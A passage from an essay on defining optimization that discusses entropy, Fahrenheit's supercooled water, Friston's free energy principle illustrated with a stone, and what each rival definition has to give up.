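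Tyler replied that one can pour water over a surface of any shape to look for low points of any function of one or two variables. He also doubted that retargetability was part of the standard meaning of optimization. I think he is right about the water, but his example resembles the mould because the person who carves the surface supplies the function. The water would run down an uncarved hillside in the same way.

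Tyler also distinguished maximizing entropy from obeying the second law, which requires only that total entropy not fall. Fahrenheit's sealed water is a counterexample to the stronger claim that nature always produces entropy as fast as possible. It stayed liquid at −9 °C, although freezing would have raised the total entropy.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a principle that covers an even wider range of things. Despite its name, it concerns variational free energy, a quantity from statistics, and not the free energy that falls when water freezes. In bits,

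F = −log₂ p(s) + D(q ‖ p(·|s)).

Here s is the state of a thing's boundary, and p is a model of how the boundary and the outside world are related. The thing's internal state represents q, an estimate of the outside world. The first term measures how unexpected the boundary's state is, and the second measures how far q is from the best estimate that the boundary's state allows. According to the principle, anything that persists and whose inside and outside affect each other only through a boundary will behave as though it were keeping F low.

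A common objection is that this applies to stones. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be hot or cold, and a stone's surface is warm on 90 per cent of hot days and 10 per cent of cold ones. Let a warm interior stand for 90 per cent confidence that the day is hot, and a cool interior for 10 per cent. If the surface has just become warm and the interior is still cool, F is about 3.5 bits. As heat soaks in, F falls to 1 bit. This counts as inferring the weather only because we chose what the interior temperature stands for.

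Many defenders of the principle accept that it covers stones, but they distinguish between kinds of system. Inert things have no active states, which are the parts of a system's boundary through which its inside affects the outside. Active things have them, and some also have internal states that we can interpret as representing the results of their own future actions. Only systems of this last kind can be described as planning.

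These distinctions are sensible, but if we need them to separate a person from a stone, the principle doesn't do so by itself. They are also hard to apply. A growing crystal releases heat into the liquid around it, so on a simple reading it affects the outside and counts as active. A thermostat is active too, although neither the crystal nor the thermostat plans.

### What each side has to give up

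People who require sensing cannot call a shell, a mould or a timer an optimizer while it is in use. They can still say that something optimized it, but then they need to know its history, and their measure no longer depends only on the process they are observing. They also have to decide how much of the history to include and which alternative designs to count.

People who keep the entropy measure can't infer that something has information, a model or a goal just because it optimizes. The same applies to people who rely on attractors or variational free energy, since stones and puddles also meet those conditions.

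They also can't say that crystals optimize only "a little". By the entropy measure, freezing 18 grams of water is about 10²² times as much optimization as sorting a pack of cards, and freezing very cold helium-3 is negative optimization. To rank ice below a thermostat, they need another scale, such as how large a disturbance the system can overcome or how easily someone can give it a new target.
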